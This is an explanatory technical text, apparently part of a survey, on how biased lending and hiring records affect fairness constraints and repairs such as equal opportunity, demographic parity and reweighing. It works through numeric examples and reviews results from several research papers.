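In the running example, suppose the lender requires equal approval rates and picks the shared rate that earns the most according to its own records. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In two of the rows, the comparison group's chances of repaying run from 0.7 to 1.0 instead of 0.6 to 1.0, so 85% of that group repays, compared with 80% of the protected group.

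| Situation | Profit measured on the lender's records | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| Groups repay equally, a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers marked bad | Falls from 319 to 296 | Rises from 451 to 478 |
| Comparison group repays more often, same wrong labels | Falls from 403 to 341 | Rises from 534 to 548 |
| Comparison group repays more often, all labels correct | Falls from 583 to 571 | Falls from 583 to 571 |

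Judged by the records, requiring equal approvals causes a loss in every row, but the loss is real only in the last. In that row, the lender approves 57% of each group by lending to protected applicants with a 0.77 chance of repaying and turning away comparison applicants with a 0.82 chance. With these numbers, requiring equal approvals becomes a real gain once about 7% of the protected group's good borrowers are mislabeled.

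A lender might instead want equal opportunity, which means equal true positive rates across groups. This would also reduce profit in the last row, because a single cutoff of 0.8 gives the groups different true positive rates, and equalising them means moving at least one group away from its most profitable cutoff.

The first row is unlikely to describe real lenders, since default rates differed between groups in the fintech audit. So a lender that measures a loss of accuracy or profit under a fairness rule cannot tell whether the loss is real unless it knows how much of the difference between groups in its records is real.

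### Evidence from a hiring audit

A study of hiring offers a way to avoid assuming that groups are equally qualified. In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly assign each one a characteristic such as age. The young and old applicants are equally qualified by design, so a difference in callbacks measures discrimination.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used an earlier audit of this kind, which covered about 40,000 CVs sent to more than 13,000 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its screening. They also tried a common repair, which equalizes the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by deleting older applicants who got no callback.

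To obtain cleaner test labels, they estimated how much being young had changed each applicant's chance of a callback. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who had gained most and gave callbacks to older applicants who seemed to have been disadvantaged, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The table shows the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means the model favours the young.

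| Random forest | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal callback rates in the training data | −0.031 | 0.042 |
| Equal callback rates in the training data, with discrimination in the audit data doubled | −0.038 | 0.133 |

On the original labels, the repair seems to have gone slightly too far and to favour older applicants. On the repaired labels, the model still favours younger ones, with a disparity of 0.095 for a neural network. Making a useful skill, speaking Spanish, much more common among the young applicants in the data widened the disagreement between the two test sets. The neural network's disparity was then −0.11 on the original labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones.

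The direction of the error is more convincing than its size, because nobody knows which individual callbacks were due to age, and the result depends on which labels the researchers change. In their example, a model wrongly favours 30 of 100 rejected young applicants and 20 of 100 rejected old ones, a gap of 0.10. Relabelling 20 people in each group can raise the gap to 0.31 if the model had favoured most of them. When the training labels were also repaired, the random forest's gap fell to 0.017, but that test is partly circular because the same method repaired both sets of labels. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.59 before any repair.

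A lender could run a similar audit by giving its loan officers matched fictitious applications. This would measure the bias in labels based on their decisions, but not in repayment labels, because fictitious borrowers never repay or default.

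## When a fairness constraint recovers the right approvals

A lender that has only biased labels can still train its model under a fairness constraint. The lender then chooses the model that performs best on its records from those that treat two groups alike by some measure. Blum and Stangl proved that a lender that minimises errors subject to one such constraint, equal opportunity, can end up with exactly the model it would have learned from correct records. This can happen even though the lender calculates the measure from the biased records. The proof needs strong assumptions, and later papers reach different conclusions about how much of the result holds without them.

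### How the right approvals look on faulty records

A constraint can lead to the right approvals only if those approvals satisfy it on the lender's own records. In the running example, the right approvals are the 500 applicants in each group with a chance of repaying above 0.8. The previous section gave the rates the lender would measure for the protected group, and these are the counts behind them:

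| Records | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 800 (0.5625) | 50 of 200 (0.25) |
| A tenth of good borrowers marked bad | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 405 of 720 (0.5625) | 95 of 280 (0.34) |
| Half of good borrowers missing | 275 of 600 (46%) | 225 of 400 (0.5625) | 50 of 200 (0.25) |

The comparison group's records are correct, so its rates are those in the first row. Flipped labels make the right approvals appear to violate a requirement of equal false positive rates, and missing borrowers make them appear to violate a requirement of equal approval rates. Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates, which neither fault changes as long as it affects good borrowers at random.

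Equalized odds fails badly on the flipped records. A lender using one simple cutoff per group can satisfy it exactly only by approving everyone or no one, and approving no one looks more profitable.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a general formula for these measurements. If w is the share of people with a good label who really are good borrowers, then:

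measured true positive rate = w × true positive rate + (1 − w) × false positive rate

In both faulty copies, everyone with a good label is a good borrower, so w is 1 and the measured true positive rate is correct. A matching formula gives the measured false positive rate. After flipping, 200 of the 280 people with a bad label are bad borrowers and the other 80 are good borrowers, so the rate is (200/280) × 0.25 + (80/280) × 0.5625 = 0.34.

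### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Passing the constraint is not enough, because some other model might also pass it and make fewer errors on the faulty records. Blum and Stangl's theorem gives the conditions under which no other model does. It assumes the following:

- The best possible rule for each group approves the same share of that group. The rules themselves may differ, and the model knows each person's group or can infer it.
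- The best rule is wrong about a fixed share η of the people it approves and the same share of those it rejects, in both groups. These errors are unrelated to people's features. Together with the first assumption, this gives the groups equal base rates.
- The comparison group's records are correct. The protected group first loses good and bad borrowers at fixed rates, and then a fixed share of its remaining good borrowers get a bad label. Within each label, chance alone decides who is affected.
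- The lender has unlimited data, can find the model with the fewest errors, and counts both kinds of error equally, which means a cutoff of 0.5.

The first two assumptions guarantee that the best rules satisfy equal opportunity on correct data. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) points out that, in general, the best rules may not satisfy it.

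Let r be the protected group's share of the population, b the share of its good borrowers who stay in the records, d the share of its bad borrowers who stay, and f the flip rate. The lender recovers the best rules if both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × b × (1 − 2f) − η × d] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × d − η × b × (1 − 2f)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rules make fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone would, and the second ensures that they make fewer than approving everyone would.

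The running example has to change to fit these assumptions. Suppose each group has 500 strong applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying and 500 weak ones with a 0.25 chance, so η is 0.25. The best rule approves the strong applicants. Now 40% of the protected group's good borrowers get a bad label. A strong applicant's recorded chance falls to 0.45, which is below the cutoff of 0.5, so a model without a constraint rejects the whole group. These are the errors the lender would count on its records:

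| Decisions | Comparison group | Protected group | Total | Equal opportunity on the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 250 | 350 | 600 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 800 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Approve strong comparison applicants only | 250 | 300 | 550 | No |

The last row has the fewest errors, but the constraint rules it out. A lender that rejects every protected applicant must also reject every comparison applicant, which adds 250 errors to avoid 50. Among the decisions the constraint allows, the right ones have the fewest errors.

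The proof shows that the lender need not consider any other models. If a model rejects some strong applicants in a group and approves some weak ones, correcting some of both mistakes can reduce the recorded errors without changing the group's true positive rate. That leaves models that only reject too many people or only approve too many, and equal opportunity requires them to do so to the same extent in both groups. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that extent, so the minimum is at one end of the range, which is one of the first three rows of the table.

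The conditions are exact. If the first fails, the lender ends up rejecting everyone, and if the second fails, it ends up approving everyone. Both are easy to meet when the protected group is small. If the group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the lender recovers the best rules however many of the group's borrowers are missing or mislabelled, short of all of them.

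### Why the size of the comparison group matters

For label bias alone, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to:

r × f < (1 − 2η) / (2 × (1 − η))

The right-hand side is the flip rate at which an unconstrained model starts rejecting the whole protected group. It is 33% when η is 0.25. The constraint has the same effect as spreading the protected group's wrong labels over everybody. This raises the flip rate the lender can tolerate to 67% if the protected group is half of the population, but only to 37% if it is nine tenths.

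With a strict cutoff, the constraint stops recovering the right approvals at a lower flip rate. Suppose half of each group has a 0.9 chance of repaying and half has a 0.7 chance, and the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it counts both errors equally, but the same reasoning applies. Without a constraint, the lender stops approving the stronger half of the protected group once the flip rate passes 11%. With equal opportunity and groups of equal size, it keeps approving them until the flip rate passes 22%, then lends to nobody in either group.

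### Applicants close to the cutoff

In the original running example, chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, and equal opportunity does not recover the right approvals. With groups of equal size and a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers marked bad, the lender approves 39% of each group, the same share as when its model has no information about group.

The constraint closes the 22-point approval gap and raises the lender's true profit, but total approvals barely change. Almost all of the protected group's extra loans replace loans to creditworthy applicants in the comparison group.

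Sharma and Deshpande's proof shows why the theorem guarantees more. The constrained model amounts to a separate cutoff for each group on the true chance of repaying. In Blum and Stangl's setting, nobody's chance lies between η and 1 − η, so a cutoff can move anywhere in this range without changing a decision, and the two conditions keep both cutoffs inside it. The running example has no such empty range, so someone loses a loan with each small shift in the cutoff.

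Sharma and Deshpande use the same insight to relax the theorem's assumption about errors. The best rule's error rate may vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit δ below one half. The original conditions are still sufficient with δ in place of η, but the groups must still have equal base rates.

They also extend the result to data with no empty range by letting a model decline to decide. If the penalty for declining is δ times the penalty for an error, the best such model declines whenever the chance of a good outcome is between δ and 1 − δ. A model trained on the biased records under equal opportunity then makes the same decisions as the best declining model for everybody else, provided the earlier conditions hold and the best declining model satisfies equal opportunity. With δ at 0.25, the best declining model would decline on 375 of the 1,000 protected applicants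 in the running example, those with chances between 0.6 and 0.75. A lender could pass such cases to staff, though it would then depend on their judgement for more than a third of the group.

Another theorem covers any data and any type of model, but requires the best model to be robust, meaning that it stays the best when the probabilities in the data shift by up to a small tolerance ε. For label bias alone, the condition reduces to r × f ≤ ε, so the same dilution applies. For omission, the group can lose most of its records, but the fraction of good borrowers who remain must be within a factor of about 1 ± ε of the fraction of bad borrowers who remain. The running example, which loses half of the good borrowers and none of the bad ones, fails this condition for any small ε.

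Bias can also build up over several rounds of record-keeping, which Sharma and Deshpande treat as repeated applications of the same model. If each round mislabels a tenth of the good borrowers who are still labeled correctly, 65% of all good borrowers are mislabeled after ten rounds and 69% after eleven. In the example with strong and weak applicants, the constraint would recover the right approvals after ten rounds but not after eleven.

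### When the wrong labels are not random

The results so far depend on label flips being equally common among approved and rejected good borrowers. Suppose all 80 mislabelled borrowers in the running example have repayment chances below 0.8, so that a correct model would reject them. The right approvals then include 450 of the 720 people with a good label, which gives a measured true positive rate of 0.625, compared with 0.5625 for the comparison group. The lender therefore seems to favour the protected group, and equal opportunity requires it to remove an advantage that does not exist.

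The next table compares this case with the others. Each cell gives the approval rate for the protected group, then for the comparison group, when the lender picks the cutoffs that are most profitable according to its records. The correct rate is always 50% for both groups.

| Fault in the protected group's records | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 good borrowers marked bad at random | 28%, 50% | 39%, 39% | 39%, 39% |
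| 80 marked bad by a score penalty | 32%, 50% | 39%, 41% | 40%, 40% |
| 80 marked bad, all with chances below 0.8 | 50%, 50% | 47%, 53% | 50%, 50% |
| Half of good borrowers missing | 28%, 50% | 39%, 39% | 41%, 37% |

In the third row, the lender would have made the right decisions without any constraint, because the labels are correct for everyone it should approve. Imposing equal opportunity creates a gap of 6 percentage points. This pattern is plausible, because a lender that assumes all its rejected applicants would have defaulted also mislabels applicants below an old cutoff.

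A score penalty, which mainly mislabels borderline borrowers, falls between the first and third rows. It raises the measured true positive rate of the right approvals to 0.59, so the constraint's target is again wrong, though only slightly. This helps explain why experiments with score penalties are less encouraging than the theorem. For example, in the lending simulation from Baumann's thesis, decision rules that equalised the recorded true positive rates left the actual rates unequal.

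### Which constraints still hold on correct data

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, by Liao and Naghizadeh, examines whether a lender that satisfies a fairness constraint on biased records also satisfies it in reality, even if it approves the wrong number of people. This is an easier question than Blum and Stangl's. In the model, each applicant has a single score and the lender chooses a cutoff for each group to maximise profit.

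When some of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers get a bad label at random, a lender that satisfies demographic parity or equal true positive rates on the mislabeled data provably satisfies the same constraint on correct data. This does not hold for equal false positive rates. But the cutoffs are higher for both groups, and the lender's profit is lower, than under the same constraint with correct records. In the running example, the lender approves 39% of each group instead of 50%.

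Without a constraint, errors in one group's records don't affect the other group's cutoff. Liao and Naghizadeh infer that a lender then has little reason to spend money correcting the records of a small group. Under a constraint, the same errors distort decisions about both groups, so correcting them is worth more.

They tested this on FICO credit scores, treating the repayment rate at each score as the truth. The full version, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022), sets the loss on each default at ten times the gain on each repaid loan, which implies approving applicants whose probability of repayment is above 0.91. Of the people in the two groups compared, 12% were Black and 88% were White, and their repayment rates were 34% and 76% respectively. The researchers then reduced Black people's recorded repayment rates by up to half, using the same proportion at every score.

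Without a constraint, the lender soon excluded the whole Black group, which takes a flip rate of just over 9% at such a strict cutoff. All the fairness constraints prevented the exclusion. The gap in approval rates stayed small under demographic parity, as did the gap in true positive rates under equal opportunity. When the lender tried to equalise false positive rates, the gap between them grew from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Cutoffs rose least under equal opportunity.

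The FICO results show that a constraint can keep a group from being shut out, but not that it restores the right approvals. The groups' repayment rates differ so much that the most profitable decisions on correct data would not satisfy demographic parity.

Using the German Credit dataset, Liao and Naghizadeh flipped up to half of the good labels of applicants under 30 to bad and averaged the results over 30 runs. For every 10-point increase in the flip rate, the gap in false positive rates grew by about 1.9 points when the model had to equalise those rates. The gap in true positive rates grew by 0.7 points under equal opportunity, and the approval gap hardly changed under demographic parity. These results fit the theory, although equal opportunity was a little less stable than expected from the proof.

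If the errors instead favour the comparison group, so that some of its bad borrowers are labelled good, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold on correctly labelled data, but equal opportunity generally fails. In the Adult income data, each 10 points of such flips among men widened the gap in true positive rates by 5.4 points under equal opportunity. German Credit showed almost no effect, partly because only 15% of its applicants are older people with bad credit, which left few labels to flip.

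Wrong features are harder to deal with than wrong labels. If the lender's records understate the scores of everyone in a group, none of the three constraints generally holds on correctly measured scores. Some constraints can still hold if the errors affect only good or only bad borrowers. In a simulation with 100,000 people, Liao and Naghizadeh understated the average score of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers by up to 20%. Equal false positive rates still held, because the bad borrowers' scores were correct, but equal opportunity and demographic parity both failed. A credit file that leaves out rent payments might cause an error like this if mostly good borrowers lose points.

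### When bad borrowers also get good labels

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, are much more pessimistic about equal opportunity than Blum and Stangl. The important difference is that Wang and colleagues let bad borrowers get good labels, as well as the reverse. They present their setting as more general because error rates differ between groups, but that cannot explain the different results, because error rates also differ when Blum and Stangl allow errors in only one group.

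If some bad borrowers are labelled good, w in the formula above is less than 1 and the measured true positive rate is wrong. Suppose half of the protected group's 200 bad borrowers in the running example had a good label. The right approvals would then include 475 of the 900 people labelled good. The measured rate would be 0.53 instead of 0.5625, and the constraint would lead the lender to approve too many people in the group.

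A model that ignores group membership can do worse. Wang and colleagues consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one in which both kinds of label are wrong equally often. If a model that ignores group membership has equal measured true positive rates in the two groups, it must approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless. The weighted-average formula gives the same result, because the measured rate in the mislabelled group is an average of the true and false positive rates, so it can match the true positive rate in the other group only if those two rates are equal. A model that sets a separate cutoff for each group can avoid this problem.

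In one of their worked examples, a quarter of one group's labels are wrong and the other group's are all correct. Judged by the recorded labels, the best single rule with equal measured rates approves 50% of the good cases in each group. It actually approves 67% in the mislabelled group and 50% in the other. Without the constraint, the rule with the fewest recorded errors would have approved 67% and 100%, respectively. The constraint narrows the true gap here, but only by rejecting more good cases in the correctly labelled group, with no benefit to the mislabelled group.

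Their experiment on the Adult data shows a similar loss. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and trained a model with and without equal opportunity. The figures imply that a positive label here means a lower income.

| Measured on correct labels | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97% | 96% |
| True positive rate, men | 92% | 98% |
| False positive rate, women | 53% | 78% |
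| False positive rate, men | 47% | 84% |
| Accuracy, women | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy, men | 80% | 73% |

The model lost more accuracy on men than on women, even though all the men's labels were correct. In lending, false positive rates this high would mean many defaults.

Wang and colleagues then flipped labels in both directions for every group in five data sets and trained models under equalized odds. On Adult, the largest gap in error rates between groups, measured against the correct labels, was 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a model trained on correct labels. They did not include a model trained on the corrupted labels without a constraint, so the results show that the constraint failed to equalize error rates, but not that it widened the gap.

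Correcting both the training errors and the constraint for known flip rates reduced the Adult gap to 1.5 points or less. On German Credit, one of the two corrections widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8. The other brought it to exactly zero with 70% accuracy, but approving every applicant would give the same gap and accuracy, because 70% of applicants have a good label.

The formula for the true gap under equalized odds assumes that, once the recorded label is known, the true label gives no further information about the model's decision. This assumption fails when labels are flipped at random, because a good borrower mislabelled as bad is still more likely to get a loan than a borrower who is actually bad. In the running example, the formula gives a true positive rate of 0.54 for the protected group, but the actual rate is 0.5625.

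### Three verdicts on demographic parity

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the best rules. Sharma and Deshpande prove that it can, under conditions much like those for equal opportunity. Liao and Naghizadeh call demographic parity robust. These papers disagree mostly because they consider different biases in the data and define success differently.

In Blum and Stangl's worked example, half of a group is truly positive, the best rule makes no mistakes, and half of the group's positives are missing from the records. The best rule then approves a third of the group's members in the records instead of half, so it fails demographic parity on those records. For flipped labels, Blum and Stangl say only that demographic parity has similar limitations. That seems to be a mistake, because flipping a label does not change who is in the records or whom a rule approves.

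Sharma and Deshpande's theorem covers both faults, but its proof assumes that the bias leaves each group's approval rate unchanged. That assumption holds for label flips and random removal but not when good borrowers are more likely to be missing, and the theorem's conditions wrongly predict success in Blum and Stangl's counterexample. For label bias alone, the theorem holds, and its conditions simplify to those for equal opportunity. The two constraints then work equally well, as the first row of the table of approvals illustrates.

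Liao and Naghizadeh judge demographic parity by whether approval rates remain equal in reality. Under label errors they do, whichever labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test demographic parity, but the same argument applies to their two-way errors. Equal approval rates can still be too low in both groups, and they are the wrong target when the groups actually repay at different rates.

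A lender that suspects its training data is missing borrowers can avoid the problem in Blum and Stangl's example by measuring approval rates on everyone who applied. This requires a record of all applications but no repayment labels. In the last row of the table, demographic parity would then give 39% in each group, the same as equal opportunity, instead of 41% and 37%. This method does not help if the missing people never applied.

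## How common fairness repairs perform against each bias

A lender with flawed records can constrain the model to give equal opportunity, change the records before training, or change the decisions afterwards. Each repair relies on an assumption about what went wrong, so one that corrects wrong labels can do damage when the problem is that people are missing from the records.

### What each repair changes

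- Reweighing keeps every record but counts some more heavily than others. A record with label y from group a gets the weight P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a). This is how common that combination would be if label and group were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. After weighting, both groups have the same base rate.
- Massaging changes labels. A ranking model scores everyone in the records. The program then relabels the protected group's highest-ranked bad borrowers as good and the same number of the comparison group's lowest-ranked good borrowers as bad, until the base rates match.
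- Removing group membership deletes that column before training.
- Adjusting decisions after training leaves the model alone. The reject option method looks only at people near the cutoff, where it turns rejections into approvals for the protected group and approvals into rejections for the comparison group. Equalized odds adjustment instead changes decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to make the groups' measured error rates match. A calibrated version gives some randomly chosen people their group's average score.
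- Constrained training builds the fairness rule into the learning. The exponentiated gradient method trains a series of models and, after each one, raises the penalty for any disparity that is still too large. The finished system picks at random among these models for each decision, so two applicants with identical files can get different answers.

### The repairs in the running example

Suppose half of the protected group's good borrowers are missing from the records, leaving 400 good and 200 bad borrowers, while the comparison group has 800 good and 200 bad. Reweighing gives the protected group's good borrowers a weight of 1.125 and its bad borrowers 0.75, which multiplies the group's odds of repaying by 1.5. It multiplies the comparison group's odds by 0.75. Because the missing borrowers had already halved the protected group's odds, both groups appear to have three quarters of their true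 odds after reweighing. The lender therefore approves 39% of each group, when it should approve 50%.

The next table shows the results of the same reasoning for other faults. Each cell gives the approval rate for the protected group, then for the comparison group. The model has each applicant's group as an input unless the lender has removed it, and no other feature is a proxy for group. To equalize approval rates, the lender picks the most profitable pair of cutoffs that gives both groups the same rate on its own records.

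| Fault in the records | No repair | Reweighing | Group removed | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of protected group's good borrowers marked bad | 28%, 50% | 38%, 41% | 39%, 39% | 39%, 39% |
| Half of protected group's good borrowers missing | 28%, 50% | 39%, 39% | 39%, 39% | 41%, 37% |
| The same, and half of comparison group's bad borrowers missing | 28%, 83% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 53%, 46% |
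| Half of protected group's bad borrowers missing | 83%, 50% | 63%, 63% | 63%, 63% | 61%, 64% |
| None, but comparison group's chances run from 0.7 to 1.0 | 50%, 67% | 57%, 57% | 50%, 67% | 57%, 57% |

Reweighing closes the gap completely when people are missing from the training data because of their label, provided the groups truly have the same base rate. This is because omission and reweighing each multiply the odds of everyone in a group by a constant. Flipped labels lower the scores of the safest applicants in a different way, so reweighing leaves a small gap.

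Closing the gap restores the right approvals only when the combined base rate is also correct. This happens when good borrowers are missing from one group and bad borrowers from the other at the same rate, because the two omissions cancel out in the total.

If the records are accurate and the comparison group really is more likely to repay, both reweighing and equal approval rates move the lender away from the most profitable decisions. Removing group membership does no harm here, because people with the same features repay equally often in both groups. Removal is weaker when other features act as proxies for group membership. In the earlier example where the applicant's district was a proxy, flipped labels still left an 8-point gap after removal.

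The effect of massaging on approval rates depends on how closely the model follows individual labels, so counting the labels it changes is more informative. With a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers marked bad, massaging relabels 40 people in each group. About 25 of the 40 protected borrowers really were good, but the other 15 had defaulted, and all 40 labels changed in the comparison group had been correct. The number of wrong labels rises from 80 to about 109, though they are now spread across both groups. If half of the protected group's good borrowers are missing instead, massaging changes 50 labels in each group, all of which were correct.

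### Eight repairs on student records

Legast and colleagues tested eight repairs on their student records, again evaluating random forests on the unaltered data. They excluded random removal from this comparison because it had almost no effect. Self-selection makes the protected group look better than it is, while malicious selection makes it look worse than the other group.

| Repair | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
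|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Close to the fair model | Close to the fair model |
| Massaging | Helped | New unfairness | New unfairness |
| Group membership removed | Helped | Close to the fair model | Close to the fair model |
| Equalized odds adjustment | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | No help or some harm |
| Calibrated equalized odds adjustment | No help or some harm | New unfairness | New unfairness |
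| Reject option, equal approval rates | Close to the fair model | New unfairness | New unfairness |
| Reject option, equal true positive rates | Varied | New unfairness | Varied |
| Reject option, average of both error-rate gaps | Varied | No help or some harm | Varied |

The "fair model" here is trained on the original records without a repair. The verdicts do not cover the most extreme bias levels, and they summarise results that differed between data sets.

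Reweighing worked well against selection bias, for the reason the running example suggests. It kept accuracy about the same as without repair or improved it, and usually reduced the difference in pass rates. It mostly helped against label bias too, but less than several other repairs did, and it lowered accuracy when the level of bias was high.

The reject option with equal approval rates was the best repair for moderate and strong label bias. A score penalty mislabels people just above the pass mark, and the reject option reverses decisions in the same region. Equal approval rates are also a sound target, since wrong labels do not affect measured approval rates. With weak label bias, the reject option could do more harm than good, and it lowered accuracy in the smaller data set.

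Under malicious selection, equal approval rates are the wrong target. The records contain too few good candidates from the protected group and too many from the comparison group, so a model that treats everyone correctly seems to favour the comparison group. Removing this apparent gap overcorrects. In the running example, equalising approval rates on such records leads to approval for 53% of the protected group and 46% of the comparison group, although the groups are equally creditworthy. Massaging also overcorrected in the student data, but by less, because the correction went through training instead of being applied directly to the decisions.

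Self-selection makes the protected group look too good, so an unrepaired model may favour it. Massaging, as the researchers applied it, and the reject option can only move outcomes in that group's favour, so they either widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Massaging did more damage than the reject option because it turned many correct training labels into wrong ones, while the reject option needed to change fewer decisions.

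These methods require the disadvantaged group to be specified, and software can select the wrong one. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that predict which students need help, describes repairs that selected the disadvantaged group by size, including one that used the smallest group. In the science course that Legast and colleagues used, men were the protected group and made up 82% of the students, so a rule based on size would have helped the wrong group.

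Equalized odds adjustment failed mainly because it compares error rates calculated from the faulty labels. Where it narrowed the gap between groups, it usually lowered accuracy and treated individuals less evenly. The software's version also used yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, and it failed when a group received no positive predictions. This matters to lenders with strict cutoffs, since modest label errors can leave a whole group without approvals.

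Removing group membership worked surprisingly well, but the data were favourable because group and outcome were nearly unrelated in the original records. The researchers expect it to work less well where other features reveal group membership. Credit files that include addresses, occupations and spending patterns are much less favourable because these details can reveal it. Removing group membership also lowered accuracy when the penalty affected most of the class.

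Legast and colleagues did not test constrained training. They were concerned that it can meet a fairness target by choosing a minority's worst members over its better ones, and they cited earlier work on this problem.

### Earlier tests that included constrained training

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) applied Blum and Stangl's bias model to German Credit, with women as the protected group, and to Adult, Compas, a bank marketing data set and one synthetic data set. For each, they made 100 training sets in which the protected group kept between 10% and 100% of its positive records and between 10% and 100% of its negative ones. They made another ten with label-flip rates from 0 to 0.9. They left the test data unaltered and ran everything five times.

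Many repairs became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and often did worse than a logistic regression with no repair. Performance changed little for three methods: reweighing, exponentiated gradient, and an adaptive form of reweighing that a separate team designed for label bias. Exponentiated gradient and the adaptive method also had smaller gaps in error rates than ordinary reweighing. A version of exponentiated gradient that uses a single model instead of a random mixture of models was very unstable, so the researchers suggested that randomness might help.

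A stable model can still be consistently unfair. The test data also kept any faults and real group differences they already had. The German Credit test set would have contained only about 300 applicants, so its results are uncertain, particularly for women. Equalized odds adjustment kept error rates fairly even on the other data sets but not on German Credit, the only one about credit risk.

Sharma and colleagues also proved a bound on how badly reweighing can perform when some of one group's positive or negative records are missing. The bound depends on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. With enough data, the reweighed model's expected loss is at most about 16 / α³ times the lowest possible loss. In the running example, the smallest combination has 200 people and the largest has 800, so α is 0.25 and the multiplier is 1,024, which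 is too loose to reassure a lender. The bound holds as long as some of the affected records remain, but it does not cover flipped labels.

### The agent-based loan simulation

Inácio and colleagues tested both reweighing and constrained training on simulated loan applications. Their program creates people one by one, in a privileged group A and a protected group B, and lets them interact over 10,000 time steps. The groups are unequal from the start:

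| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, in the simulation's units | 50 to 89 | 30 to 59 |
| Chance of having a job | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of owning a car | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of owning a house | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Wealth and education determine a person's "trust", and people with enough trust can join a network of peers who occasionally exchange money. Each person connects to at most three peers, and their trust moves towards the average trust of those peers. Group A dominates the network and so gains more from it.

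Each applicant gets a qualification score, and those above a threshold receive a positive label. The program then flips 5% of labels at random to imitate measurement error. The researchers multiplied group A's scores by 1 + β and group B's by 1 − β, with β set to 0, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. They also set group A's share of applicants to 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%, and combined every β with every share to give 16 scenarios.

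For each scenario, they trained one model on all the data at once and another on a stream of applications, 100 at a time. The first was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They hid wealth, education, trust and the credit score from the models. They compared no repair with four repairs: ordinary reweighing, fixed weights of 0.5 for group A and 1.5 for group B, exponentiated gradient under demographic parity, and exponentiated gradient under equalized odds. The performance ranking combined accuracy with four similar measures, and the fairness ranking combined the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates.

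| Repair | First for performance, all data at once | First for fairness, all data at once | First for performance, stream | First for fairness, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reweighing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed weights | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Demographic parity constraint | 0 | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Equalized odds constraint | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Taken at face value, a lender should choose demographic parity for fairness and equalized odds for performance. The results for each group make that advice doubtful. These come from the scenarios with equal numbers in both groups and all the data available at once:

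| β and repair | Group A approved | Group B approved | Share of group B's approvals with a good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 63% | 15% | 98% |
| 0, demographic parity | 54% | 53% | 30% |
| 0.4, none | 72% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.4, equalized odds | 69% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.4, demographic parity | 58% | 66% | 8% |
| 0.6, none | 72% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.6, demographic parity | 9% | 24% | 16% |

The test labels carry the injected bias because the program makes them from the adjusted score, and the paper describes no separate record of who would have qualified without the adjustment. A group's base rate equals its approval rate times the share of those approvals with a good label, divided by its true positive rate. For group B, the base rate falls from 17% when β is 0 to 6% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.6. A model that corrected for the penalty would therefore score lower on performance.

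Biased labels do not fully justify the demographic parity model's approvals, however. Even with β at 0, only about 17% of group B has a good label. With β at 0.4, the model approves 66% of the group, so at most about a quarter of those approvals could go to people who would have qualified without the penalty. The rest would go to people who would not qualify even without it, partly because the simulation made them poorer and less often employed. Whether that is fair depends on whether a lender should compensate for those disadvantages.

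At β = 0.6, the demographic parity model ranked first for fairness while approving 12% of group A's good borrowers and 77% of group B's. Only about 30 people in group B were labeled good in that test set, and many of those labels were probably due to chance. Flipping 5% of labels at random would give about 5% of a group a good label even if nobody in it had qualified.

The equalized odds constraint barely changed the decisions. At 0.4, the true positive rates were 0.92 for group A and 0.57 for group B, compared with 0.95 and 0.57 without a repair. The constraint ranked first for performance largely because it stayed close to the unrepaired model, and performance was measured on biased labels. The effect may be small because boosted trees fit their training labels so closely that the groups' error rates already look similar during training. The researchers instead suggest that the two groups'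 trade-offs between true and false positives may have no point in common.

Reweighing also had a modest effect, raising group B's approval rate from 15% to 17% with no penalty and from 6% to 9% with a penalty of 0.4. The features predict the labels well in this simulation, so few people have scores near the cutoff, and multiplying their odds changes few decisions. The effect could be larger at a real lender with less informative applicant files.

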